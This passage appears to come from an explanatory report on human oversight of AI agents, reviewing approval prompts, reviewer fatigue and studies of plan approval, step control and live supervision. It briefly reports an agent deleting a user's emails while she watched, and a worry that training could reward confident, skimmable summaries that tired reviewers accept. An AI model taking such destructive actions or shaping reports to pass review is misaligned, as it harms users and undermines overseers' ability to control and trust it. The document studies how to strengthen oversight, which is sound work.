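People also don't always act on what they see. Perez describes an accident near Boston in February 2026, when a man became trapped at the foot of an escalator and later died. Riders walked past him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. The danger was far easier to recognize than a wrong address in a scrolling list of an agent's steps.

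Automatic warnings can help people notice problems. Perez cites one study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps before they happened. If the agent takes a step every two seconds, that gives six to eight seconds of warning, which is plenty for a program that can pause the agent but may be too little for a person who has been reading something else. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw, an agent used by Meta's alignment director, deleted all her emails even though she was watching the screen.

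### The case that people cannot do the job

In the formula, a person contributes only through the catch rate, and one line of argument holds that automation itself lowers this rate. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants, observes that automating a process can expand the problems with its human operator rather than remove them. The machine takes over the routine work and leaves people to monitor it and deal with whatever it can't handle. They then lose the practice that would have prepared them for those cases.

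Bainbridge also doubted that people could do the monitoring. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020), Bainbridge's paper cites vigilance studies to argue that even a highly motivated person can't watch a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. The average OSWorld 2.0 task takes longer, at roughly 40 minutes. But the limit applies to continuous watching, so a prompt that calls the director back at the right moment avoids it.

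Reviewers' loss of practice is harder to avoid. A director who has left the monthly report to an agent for a year may no longer remember which orders the department excludes from it, and an approval prompt can't supply that knowledge.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. Most of the research suggested that people could not provide the oversight the policies called for. The policies also created a false sense of security, which made it easier to adopt flawed algorithms and reduced the accountability of the vendors and policymakers responsible for them.

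The research Green reviewed was mostly about people judging an algorithm's advice in government and similar settings, which is quite different from approving an email. The second flaw applies more directly to email approval. If a company drops its block on outside addresses because a director now approves each email, the director's 60% catch rate replaces a rule that might have stopped nearly every such message. The approval prompt has then made the company less safe, even though its expected gain is positive compared with no check at all. Perez notes that the person in this position has been called a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs the blame without real control.

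*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, applies the argument to agents and particularly emphasizes the demands on a reviewer's memory. To judge one action well, a reviewer has to keep in mind the agent's goal, its plan, what it has already done and where it is now, and piece this together from long records scattered across the interface. Bainbridge observed that plant operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. A director who opens an approval prompt between two meetings hasn't had that preparation.

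The other demand comes from the reviewer's role. A user has to grant permissions, check accuracy, judge safety and anticipate consequences while trying to get the job done. The director wants the report to go out before the sales meeting but is also supposed to look for reasons to hold it back. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, training could favor confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. The paper doesn't report that this has happened in a product.

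One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in a plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

These arguments don't establish the catch rate, but they make it plausible that the rate is low and falls with use. That would be a serious problem for a company that relies on approval as its main protection. Still, the email prompt in the worked example needs a catch rate of only 3% to break even, so asking for approval can be worthwhile even when the reviewer is unreliable.

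### Making the reviewer's job easier

Most people who reply to this case accept that reviewers' attention is limited and try to demand less of it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) also argues for keeping people involved at all, because the human variability that designers often treat as a weakness also makes many of their solutions work. For example, a director might remember meeting Dana Reyes at the customer's office, a fact that no rule about addresses would contain.

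The simplest change is to ask for approval less often. In a report prepared for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues propose letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and reserving human review for actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar, far-reaching or uncertain, or that reach outside the organization. Mitchell and colleagues suggest grouping related actions so that a person reviews a finished unit of work all at once. Grouping would suit the 30 formatting changes, which the director could judge from one preview. It would suit 30 separate emails less well, because approving them together would carry the same risk as Cowork's "Approve All" button.

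Reid and colleagues also recommend limiting how much one person reviews in a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. The organization would track signs of strain, such as approvals per hour, the time spent on each and the age of waiting requests. When the load exceeds the limit, the system would have to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Reid and colleagues give no figure for a safe load. If only the director understands the sales data, it is hard to share the reviewing, so in a small office a limit will probably mean a slower agent.

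An organization can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting known errors among the real requests. For example, it could plant an email with a wrong address that the mail system will not deliver even if the reviewer approves it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people work towards it. Reviewers might get better at spotting the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

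The remaining reply is to limit the harm from mistakes. If the agent works on a copy of the workbook and keeps its emails as drafts or in a delayed outbox, a harmful action does less damage and the director has more time to stop it. This relies less on constant attention than the other changes do, although someone still has to notice the error eventually. However, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that rolling back may be impossible when an agent takes irreversible actions, and that effective oversight can remove much of the benefit of having an agent work on its own.

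### Which quantities have to be measured

A company can estimate the loss from a bad email or a needless refusal from its records and priorities, and it can measure how long reviews take. It can't work out the other three quantities by argument: how often the agent is wrong, how often the reviewer catches the agent's mistakes, and how often the reviewer refuses good work.

The catch rate is the hardest to measure because harmful actions are rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example about automated graders that applies equally to people. Missing one defect changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points if a sample of 100 ordinary items contains two defects, but by only 2.5 points if the sample contains 40 planted defects. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing what reviewers catch under their normal load with what careful reviewers find when they have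 enough time. A test for approval fatigue would also have to compare the same people early and late in a session, with easy and difficult prompts spread evenly between the two.

To measure how often an agent is wrong, people must first agree on what counts as wrong. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. People can also misjudge how reliable an agent is. Many participants in the checkpoint study by Zhou, Roy and colleagues considered shopping trivial and expected few checks, although agents often failed at it.

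These measurements also go out of date. If a new model makes harmful emails ten times rarer, so that *p* falls from 0.02 to 0.002, the prompt is still worth about $1.15 per email with an attentive reviewer but loses about $0.85 per email with an inattentive one.

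## A controlled study of step-by-step control in spreadsheets

Few experiments measure how well people catch an agent's errors in real office software. The closest is probably the test of PISTA, a step-by-step Excel agent that Sabouri and colleagues built. PISTA runs in a panel beside an ordinary worksheet. It carries out one meaningful piece of work, shows the user what it did, and waits before starting the next. During each pause, the user can question the step, change it or let the agent continue.

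### Five difficulties with a simpler version

Sabouri and colleagues first built a prototype with only two features. The agent planned the whole task and then waited for a click before each step, and the user could correct any single step in plain language. Eight people, half of them computer scientists, spent 15 minutes using it to work out restocking orders for a food warehouse. They liked seeing the work in steps but ran into five difficulties, which shaped the features of PISTA.

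| Difficulty | What happened with the prototype | What PISTA adds |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning the agent's choices | It described each step without explaining why the agent had picked one option over another | A reason for each step, and a way to ask follow-up questions |
| Seeing the calculation | It highlighted the changed cells but left the formulas hidden behind the values | The formula, the data it reads and the cells it fills |
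| Daring to make an edit | Five people hesitated because they couldn't predict what a correction would do to later steps | Branches that keep the earlier version |
| Stating requirements in advance | Three people gave broad requests and left key decisions to the agent | An editable list of requirements |
| Knowing what to question | All eight wanted a "second pair of eyes" | Suggested questions and edits |

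Someone who notices a wrong formula may leave it alone for fear of breaking the rest of the sheet. Designers of review screens can easily overlook this hesitation to edit.

### When PISTA stops

Before it changes anything, PISTA shows an overview of the actions it plans and a list of decisions the user may care about, such as how to treat missing values. The user can add, delete, reorder or rewrite the entries. If the list for the sales report included "count all orders", the director could exclude refunds before PISTA writes any formula. But the model writes the list and may leave out the decision that matters. Sabouri and colleagues also note, citing earlier research, that a plausible plan can mislead people.

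Once the work starts, PISTA halts when the agent changes data or the logic of a calculation, for example by writing a formula or adding a column. It also halts when the agent makes a decision that affects later steps, such as summarizing orders in a pivot table instead of with formulas. PISTA groups the smaller operations needed for such a change into the same step. This rule is a compromise, because the prototype's users had found very small steps tedious and very large ones hard to check.

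Copilot Cowork asks for approval for sensitive actions, such as sending an email. PISTA stops when an action could change the result, so even an ordinary `SUMIFS` formula can make it stop. This makes PISTA much better suited to the refund error.

The program around the model runs the agent's code one step at a time, so the model can't run to the end without stopping. But the model generates the sequence of steps and presumably influences what goes into each one. If it put the regional totals, growth rates and ranking in one step, the director would get one pause instead of three.

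### Correcting the refund formula

Suppose the director doesn't mention refunds and they aren't in PISTA's list of requirements. At the step that calculates the northern total, the panel shows the formula `=SUMIFS(Amount, Region, "North")`, the two columns it uses and the cell it fills in, which now contains 620,000.

The director could spot the error by reading the formula. Someone who doesn't write formulas could also spot it from the list of columns. The Status column isn't on that list, so the total can't depend on whether a customer got a refund.

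The director clicks "Edit" on that step and types "leave out refunded orders". PISTA adds the missing condition to the formula, and the total falls to 589,000. The edit applies only to this step, so the agent doesn't redo the work before it.

Later steps depend on the total, so PISTA creates a new branch and regenerates them from the corrected figure. Suppose the North sold $570,000 in October and the West grew by 5%. The North's growth rate is 8.8% in the original branch but 3.3% in the new one, so the new summary has to name the West as the faster-growing of the two. PISTA keeps the original branch, and the director can switch between the versions by clicking on a tree diagram. Changing only the number of decimal places shown would not need a new branch, because no later calculation depends on it.

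Keeping the old version makes it safer to try a correction, but the regenerated steps may contain new mistakes. PISTA also works only inside the workbook, so it would not stop the email to the wrong Dana Reyes.

### The comparison with an ordinary spreadsheet agent

Sabouri and colleagues then asked 16 people to complete two tasks, one with PISTA and one with the same agent without PISTA's features. The version without them applied its changes directly to the sheet and wrote a summary of what it had done. The researchers varied which task went with which version.

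The researchers created both tasks by extending questions from Excel forums. In one, participants had to calculate prices with a lookup formula, summarize the distribution of costs and color-code the results. In the other, they had to weight revenue by probabilities stored on another sheet, add it up by priority and remove duplicates. Each task had five requirements, and a financial analyst confirmed that it was unambiguous and could be done within 15 minutes.

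| Average | PISTA | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Issues detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Coded segments in explanations | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Prompts per session | 3.18 or 2.19 | 4.00 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |

The difference in success was about one-seventh of one requirement per task. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The standard deviations were 0.31 for PISTA and 0.40 for the ordinary agent. A rough 95% interval, calculated as if the scores came from separate groups, runs from about 23 percentage points worse with PISTA to 29 points better. The result therefore gives no good reason to expect better spreadsheets from step-by-step control, though it doesn't show that such control is useless.

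People detected slightly more issues with PISTA, but Sabouri and colleagues report no significant difference in either success or issues detected. The errors were the agent's own mistakes, not ones planted by the researchers, and the paper doesn't report how many there were, so the share that people caught is unknown. The count also includes issues that the tool found.

The evidence on understanding is stronger. After each task, participants explained aloud what the agent had done and why. The researchers counted the segments of each explanation that described a procedure, a mechanism, a formula, an error or a specific cell or value. Participants averaged 4.38 such segments with PISTA and 2.94 without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.015). Some of the difference may reflect recall, since PISTA had just shown its users a written explanation of each step. Still, a director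 who can explain how the agent got a total can better answer questions about it at the sales meeting.

Participants also wrote much shorter prompts with PISTA. One participant wrote the ordinary agent a long request that restated which column to change, how to calculate it and where to find the prices. With PISTA, the same person only had to ask for the formula to be applied to orders 1 to 7.

It is less clear how many prompts PISTA saved. Sabouri and colleagues give its average as 3.18 prompts in one place and 2.19 in another, both compared with 4.00 for the ordinary agent. They report a significant difference only with the lower figure. The higher one may include corrections typed for single steps, which a chart in the paper separates from standard prompts, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

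In the questionnaires, people rated PISTA as more helpful and easier to guide, and reported more control over it. Twelve of the 16 felt a stronger sense of ownership of the result. These benefits are worthwhile for someone who has to put their name to a report. However, such ratings are weak evidence that people catch more errors. In the checkpoint study by Zhou and colleagues, 81% of participants agreed that checks during the task reduced errors, although the experiment had measured only time. Sabouri and colleagues themselves cite research in which people preferred the systems they performed worse with.

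### Which features people used

Branching was the most popular feature, used by 15 of the 16 participants (94%), typically three times each. Ten people (62%) used the explanations and nine (56%) used the editable list of requirements. Only six (38%) used the display of the computation logic.

The figure for branching may overstate how much people wanted to compare alternatives. PISTA creates a branch automatically when an edit affects later steps, so some people may have used branching only by making a correction. Even so, nearly everyone seems to have been willing to change the agent's course, which many of the prototype's users had been afraid to do.

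The low figure for computation logic is more worrying for the sales report, because the missing refund condition would show up in the formula and its ranges. The paper doesn't define what counted as using this feature, and a participant might have read a formula on the screen without the log recording it. But if most people read only the explanation, a sentence like "adds up November sales by region" would sound right to a director whether or not the formula excluded refunds.

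Several participants said the list of requirements flagged discrepancies they would have missed, and one said the output would have been wrong if they hadn't gone back to check. Since Sabouri and colleagues tested all the features together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. An office that wanted only one of them might do well to start with the list, which interrupts the user only once.

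### More trust without more accuracy

Several participants trusted PISTA more because they could inspect its reasoning. One therefore "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking, and considered the saved effort important for using the tool at work. Another went ahead because the steps matched what they had wanted to do.

Sabouri and colleagues interpret this growth in trust as a move towards calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the agent is. The results don't support this very well, because the finished sheets met about half of the requirements with either version, so people had little reason to trust one set of results more than the other. They may have been right to trust the steps they had checked, but the study didn't compare each person's trust in a step with whether that step was correct.

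One comment can't show how common reduced checking is, but it suggests how step-by-step control could undermine itself. A director who has approved the first three steps may feel that the review is done and approve a faulty fourth step without checking it.

### Whether people have to take part during the work

Sabouri and colleagues argue from the study that meaningful oversight depends on people taking part in decisions as the agent makes them, not on better review afterwards. They reason that later steps can hide an error that was visible when the agent made it.

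The experiment didn't test this conclusion, though the reasoning is sensible. Users of the ordinary agent got only a summary, so the experiment compared step-by-step control with poor review afterwards. A fair test would need a third group who received the finished workbook along with the same explanations, formulas and ranges that PISTA shows during the work. If that group did as well as PISTA's users, the benefit would come from the information rather than from taking part.

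An experiment published in September 2026 suggests that showing users the steps an AI agent took can considerably improve their review of its finished work. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 regular users of AI agents to judge finished work, such as screening job applicants and sorting customer reviews into a spreadsheet. In some sessions, participants could also open a diagram of the agent's steps. They judged the work correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it.

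Every piece of work in that experiment contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. Part of the improvement could therefore have come from participants being more suspicious. Wu and colleagues also didn't include a group that took part during the work, so their results can't show whether that is better than reviewing the work afterwards. The results are still a reason to take improved review afterwards seriously, and studies of another agent, Magentic-UI, also examine it.

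One task in the study closely resembles the refund problem. The agent was supposed to add only new customer reviews to a spreadsheet. It read the existing reviews but never used them to filter out the old ones, so it added everything. None of the five people without the diagram noticed the error, and only two of the six with it did. The error appeared in the diagram as a missing connection between two steps, but people tend to examine what is drawn, and a missing connection takes more thought to notice.

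### Earlier tools for editing an agent's steps

Tools that let people edit an AI system's work step by step existed before PISTA. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) built two, described in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*. One showed the assumptions, plan and code for the whole task. The other divided the task into small goals and let the user edit the assumptions behind each goal before the AI wrote the code for it. Both saved earlier versions in separate branches.

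Sabouri and colleagues describe this work as treating the user as a reviewer who comes in after the agent has acted, which doesn't quite fit the second tool, because its users could change each step before it ran. The 2024 experiment tests their conclusion better than their own study does, because its ordinary chat version let people read the code and inspect intermediate results. It also used tasks that the AI consistently got wrong without help, and the researchers told the 18 participants that finding the mistakes was their job.

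People felt more in control with the two new tools, but Kazemitabaar and colleagues found no significant difference in success, completion time or the number of hints needed. In 31 of 108 attempts, participants declared the task finished while errors remained: 13 with the chat version, 10 with the whole-task tool and 8 with the step-by-step tool. These counts favor step-by-step control, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. One participant felt less need to validate the result after inspecting each step, much like the PISTA user who checked less thoroughly.

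*WaitGPT* (2024) describes a tool that drew a live diagram of each operation as the AI analyzed a table. Users could change an operation, such as a filter, directly in the diagram. In a study with 12 people, the benefit depended on the error. When the AI had sorted numbers as text, five of six people judged the work correctly with the diagram, compared with two of six with the code alone. When the AI had failed to exclude employees on leave from a list of top salaries, four of six judged it correctly with the diagram and five of six without it. Ten of the 12 said they felt more confident in the results.

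With six people in each group, the salary result doesn't show that the diagram did harm. But it is another case in which some people overlooked a missing condition despite having the steps in front of them. The AI models in both 2024 studies are long out of date, which matters more for how often such errors occur than for how readily people notice them.

### From a one-hour session to a monthly report

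Twelve of the 16 people who tested PISTA were graduate students, the oldest was 31, and three-quarters used language models often or always, so they were not typical office workers. About 69% said they manually double-check AI calculations. Less careful users might benefit more from a tool that makes them stop, or they might just click through the pauses.

Unlike the participants, who were working on someone else's spreadsheet, a sales director knows the business and may notice that $620,000 is too high for the North in November. But the researchers chose tasks with clear requirements, so the study offers little evidence on whether PISTA helps people discover rules they have forgotten to state, such as excluding refunds.

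The tool was also new to all participants, who had ten minutes of practice before the main tasks. People may use an unfamiliar feature more in their first hour than in their third month. They may also rate a tool more favorably when they suspect that the researchers designed it, a bias that Kazemitabaar and colleagues mention as a possible influence on their results.

PISTA's measures don't include the time people spent reviewing, so a company can't use the study to decide whether the extra pauses are worth the time they take. A 15-minute task has only a few pauses, but a monthly report with 40 changes to data or formulas could have 40 each month. Neither PISTA study lasted long enough to show whether people would still read the changes by the last pause.

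## Experiments comparing plan approval, step approval and live supervision

PISTA requires the director's attention during the work. The director could instead approve a plan and leave the agent alone, or watch the whole run and step in when something looks wrong. Researchers have compared these arrangements mostly on websites and everyday errands, where wrong actions are easier to identify than in a spreadsheet.

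### Fewer wrong actions, but little better at correcting them

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four strategies for supervising an agent, testing them with 48 people on live websites. They describe each strategy by its delegation structure (roughly, how the person hands over the work) and its engagement level (roughly, how much the person takes part while the agent runs). For example, a director who approves a plan and goes to a meeting delegates the whole plan and engages little, while one who approves every click delegates single actions and engages a lot.

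The oversight strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than whether they corrected the ones they could see. The agent took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but when it did take one, people using those strategies had no comparable advantage in intervening successfully.

In the formula for the value of a prompt, plan-based supervision would therefore lower *p*, the chance of a harmful action, and do less to raise *d*, the catch rate. If the agent picks a wrong recipient in 10 of 100 reports and the director catches half of these errors, five wrong emails go out. If agreeing on a plan first cuts the wrong picks to four, only two go out, even though the director still catches half.

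A good plan also makes later prompts less valuable, because they have fewer errors to catch. In the earlier example of an email to 40 people, the same 60% cut would reduce the chance of harm from 2% to 0.8% and the value of the "Send" prompt from about $23 to about $8. The prompt would still be well worth a dollar of an attentive director's time.

The study's qualitative findings suggest that how hard it was to step in depended on both the controls people had and whether a risky moment looked like one that called for judgement. An address field fills in the same way whether the agent has picked the right Dana Reyes or the buyer, so a director has no reason to press the pause button. A note that one of the four addresses is outside the company would give the director a reason.

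Participants' ratings didn't consistently favor any one strategy. The clearest differences were in trust, and they depended on the context. Chen and colleagues conclude that effective supervision has to make the decisive moments visible early enough for someone to act, and that more human involvement alone isn't enough.

### Trust in flawed plans

If plans reduce the number of wrong actions, approving a plan seems like a low-effort form of control, since it interrupts the person directing the agent only once. Its value as a review depends on whether people can tell a good plan from a bad one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online and six everyday tasks in a simulated environment.

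The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now long outdated, and always wrote a step-by-step plan before acting. He and colleagues varied how much control participants had over the plan and over its execution. Some could edit the plan, while others had to accept it as written. During the work, some could approve, correct or replace each action, while for others the agent ran by itself. This made four groups of about 60 people. Every participant earned a small bonus for each sound plan and each correct result.

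| Correct results | Agent's original plan | No involvement | Plan editing only | Step approval only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Weekday alarms | Sound | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Return flight | Sound | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
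| Trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The averages don't differ significantly, but they combine effects that run in opposite directions. In the currency task, the plan put two trades into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always left out a trade. Step approval couldn't fix this because it gave people no way to add a missing step. Editing the plan could fix this, but only about one person in eight or ten got the task right that way.

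For the trip to Japan, the agent's plan was sound, but when carrying it out, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan didn't help. Step approval gave people a chance to correct the itinerary, but it raised the success rate only from 6% to 23%.

The two errors in the sales report differ in the same way. The missing refund rule is a flaw in the plan, while the wrong Dana Reyes appears only when the agent carries out the plan.

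Editing could also make plans worse. The agent's original alarm plan was correct, but participants' changes lowered its quality, and correct results fell from 95% to 75% when the agent then ran by itself. Across all tasks, participants used the delete-step button 394 times, the add-step button 183 times and the split-step button 126 times. One participant complained that the plans were far too detailed, so some people may have deleted details that the agent needed.

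He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, about 87% on average trusted the flawed plans, and about the same share trusted the sound ones. If these participants had approved plans on that basis, they would have stopped about 13% of both the flawed and the sound plans, which is no better than refusing plans at random. He and colleagues attribute this to how plausible the plans looked. The plans were clearly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for.

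This measure is somewhat unfair to the participants because it compares their trust with the quality of the plan, not with the outcome. Anyone who trusted the credit card plan counts as mistaken, although the agent completed that task correctly 78% of the time without help. The currency task is a fairer test because its plan failed every time unless someone changed it. In the groups that couldn't edit plans, 80% to 89% of people trusted that plan.

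About a third of the runs that started from a sound plan still ended with a wrong result. In nearly half of those failures, the agent chose the right actions but filled in at least one detail incorrectly, an error that could, for example, send a correct report to the wrong address.

Most people used the controls they were given, but their work didn't produce significantly better results overall. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could approve steps changed at least one action. Taking part required more mental effort and left people less confident in the plan or its execution. A company that counted edits and corrections would have correctly concluded that its employees were supervising the agent actively, but it couldn't have told from those counts whether the supervision improved results.

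### Whether the plan helps or the person reading it

The two studies make different comparisons, which may explain why their results appear to conflict. Chen and colleagues compared strategies built around a plan with other strategies, and link plans to fewer problematic actions. He and colleagues found that letting people edit plans did little good on average, but their agent wrote a plan in all four groups, so the experiment measures what a person's editing adds to an existing plan. Part of the benefit Chen and colleagues found may come from the plan itself, because an agent that has committed to a sequence of steps has less room to stray from the task.

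If that is right, much of the benefit could come from having the agent write a plan, and less from having the director approve it. To test this, researchers would need a group in which the agent writes a plan and follows it without showing it to anyone.

The studies also measured success differently. If a plan kept an agent from making an unwanted purchase but led to an incomplete result, Chen and colleagues would count that as an improvement and He and colleagues as a failure. The age of the model also matters, because half of the plans in the earlier experiment were flawed and a current model would probably write better ones. People would then have fewer plans to repair and more chances to spoil a good one, as they did with the alarms.

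Plan approval can still be useful for the sales report because the director knows the department's rule on refunds, while the participants had only a task description to compare the plan with. But the director has to remember that rule while reading a plan that looks complete.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

A director who watches the agent throughout could in principle catch errors in both the plan and its execution. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, September 2025) reports an experiment on live supervision. Dark patterns are designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern and a task such as buying a product or posting a comment.

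Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's web agent Operator on the other eight. The supervision was simpler than in a real product, because participants watched recordings of Operator. They could pause the recording, signal approval by letting it play, or signal disagreement by skipping the rest, but they couldn't take over and correct mistakes.

In Tang and colleagues' figures, the share of people who avoided the dark pattern was higher with supervision in ten of the 16 tasks, 100% either way in four, and lower in two, although they write that supervision reduced people's susceptibility in 14. Averaged over all the tasks, the share was 72% for people working alone and 85% for people supervising the agent. The largest improvement was for the ticked box, from 33% to 80%.

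The study compares a person alone with a person using an agent, so some of the benefit may come from the agent itself. In an earlier test on the same websites without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The results look different when separated into these two groups.

| Average share who avoided the dark pattern | Person alone | Person supervising Operator |
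|---|---|---|
| 11 tasks in which Operator had avoided it unaided | 90% | 98% |
| 5 tasks in which Operator had stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

If the recordings showed the same behavior, people did almost perfectly when they only had to let a careful agent continue. When they had to make the decision themselves, the dark pattern still worked nearly half the time. They did worse alone, so an agent that stops to ask may well have helped. But the result also shows that much can go wrong after an agent correctly recognizes that it should pause. The figures are rough because only about 11 people did each task in each condition, and each of the two declines amounts to one or two people.

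Some of the improvement came from caution. Participants often hadn't identified the dark pattern but ended the task because the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Every website in the experiment contained a dark pattern, so nobody could stop a harmless task by mistake. In an office, where most of an agent's actions are fine, the same habit would lead to many needless refusals.

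#### What the supervisors overlooked

The screen showed the agent's plan as text in one panel and its actions on the website in another. Eight participants described switching between the panels, and they often missed actions because the display changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, for instance by assuming that it had picked the cheapest product. Participants had less effort left for examining the website because they spent some on working out what the agent was doing.

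People also looked mainly at what the agent had selected. One participant accepted its choice of trash bags, then went back to the website, noticed that the bags might be smaller, and said they would not have chosen them. Another said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones." Participants reported noticing no manipulation in the websites' design in 66% of cases when supervising the agent and 59% when working alone. That difference is modest and self-reported, so the evidence that supervising makes people miss things they would otherwise notice comes more from the interviews than from the measured results.

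This narrowing of attention is a danger for the sales report, because live supervision can hide an ambiguity that the director would have noticed by doing the work. The contact list has two entries for Dana Reyes, and a director looking up the name by hand would see both. When watching the agent, the director may see only a name appear in the address field, with no sign that there was a choice.

Participants wanted Operator to consult them when several products met their request. It asked before placing an order but not before choosing among the products, which they found frustrating. One participant suggested that it present its top three choices. For the sales report, the agent could similarly show the director both people named Dana Reyes, with their employers, and ask which one is right. The director could answer at a glance.

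Most participants accepted the agent's actions between prompts unless they noticed something unexpected. When the agent asked for confirmation, they almost always examined the action before responding. This favors a few well-placed prompts over continuous watching. Tang and colleagues add that a prompt should show what the agent inspected, which options it considered and what it ignored, because otherwise people approve blindly.

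### Sharing the steps between person and agent

In the experiments so far, people mostly reviewed the agent's work. Other systems let people divide the work with the agent. The one closest to an office program is *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), which is built into a document editor for scientific researchers. The agent writes a plan in the document. Users can edit each step, assign it to the agent or do it themselves, run the steps one at a time and correct each result. Unlike the people in the *Plan-Then-Execute* study, they can change the plan after seeing the results of the first steps.

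Between October and December 2024, 16 researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chat version of the agent on open questions from their own projects. The models are now outdated, but the records of how people used the controls are still useful. Participants edited 28 of 86 steps, or about a third, and reassigned 15. They also deleted about one in six of the papers, topics and other items the agent found, which suggests that many participants were reading the results.

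With Cocoa, people spent about a third of the session just looking at the agent's output, compared with more than half with the chat version. They spent 15% of the session correcting results or doing steps themselves, compared with 3% for the nearest equivalent in chat. They found Cocoa easier to steer but rated the two systems equally useful. As in the PISTA study, people felt more in control, but there was no clear sign that the work had improved. Feng and colleagues had no answer key for these open questions, so they could not tell how many corrections were right or how many errors remained.

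Some participants checked a list of papers before letting the agent summarize them, partly to avoid running later steps twice. Others let the whole plan run and worked in parallel, confident that they could go back to any step. Either approach makes sense for a literature search, where a poor result only wastes time, but letting the whole plan run would be a mistake if its last step sends an email.

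In the lab, most people gave every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, such as developing arguments and making strategic decisions. One didn't trust the agent with the final step because no one had done that kind of work before. A one-hour experiment may therefore underestimate how often people will take over a step once they know where an agent is weak.

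*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a research prototype from Microsoft, combines most of these controls. The user edits and accepts a plan, can pause the agent at any point, and can take over the browser and hand it back. If the agent needs a new plan partway through, the user has to approve that too.

Magentic-UI also sorts actions by whether they can be reversed. It always prompts the user before actions such as uploading a file and never before actions such as scrolling. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a separate model determines whether a prompt is needed. Clicking "Send" on a webmail page would presumably fall in this middle group, so that model would determine whether the user gets a chance to check the address.

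The evaluation of Magentic-UI provides more evidence about the agent than about the people supervising it. For the benchmark tests, Mozannar and colleagues removed the user and had the system approve every plan and action automatically. They also ran tests with simulated users, which can show whether an agent benefits from help but not whether a busy person would notice an error. A separate qualitative study involved real users.

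*CowPilot* (2025) describes a simpler arrangement, a browser extension whose agent works alone or shares the task with a person. According to Tang and colleagues, the agent asks for help when it gets stuck, and this improved its overall performance. Magentic-UI is similarly instructed to try everything else before asking the user for help.

Better performance in a shared mode is weak evidence that people catch an agent's errors, because the gain may come entirely from tasks that the agent would otherwise have abandoned. An agent that can't get past a sign-in page can detect that it needs help, and the person can see what to do. An agent that has picked the wrong Dana Reyes has met no obstacle that would prompt it to ask. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective signal for the right time to interrupt someone, and they decided when to do so by trying the system out.

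### Email, calendars and documents

The *Plan-Then-Execute* results are a reason to keep the "Send" prompt for email even after the director has approved a plan. In the itinerary task, participants had to notice that the agent's choice didn't match what they had asked for, which suggests that the prompt should also repeat the relevant part of the request.

Calendar work resembles the alarm task, which combined a recurring event with an exception for one day. In that task, the agent's original plan was right, and people made it worse. A person editing an agent's plan for moving a weekly meeting could easily make a similar mistake, such as deleting the step that leaves a holiday week alone. If the agent showed a preview of the resulting calendar after the edit, the person could see the effect before any invitations went out. He et al. propose a similar check, in which the agent simulates the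 task and the user decides from the results whether to step in.

Document sharing can pose a less obvious version of the problem seen on the manipulative websites, because a sharing window may by default let anyone with the link open the file. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, two agents noticed a box already ticked to share information and left it ticked because their task didn't require changing it. Those models are outdated, but a person watching an agent share a workbook could overlook a similar default, since nothing on the screen changes when the agent accepts it.

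Results about live supervision apply only to agents that work through a visible screen. When an agent reads a mailbox or changes a calendar through a direct connection, there may be no page to watch, so the person relies on the step log and the prompts. The person no longer has to follow two panels at once, but also can't see the surrounding page, where an attentive person might have noticed the second Dana Reyes.

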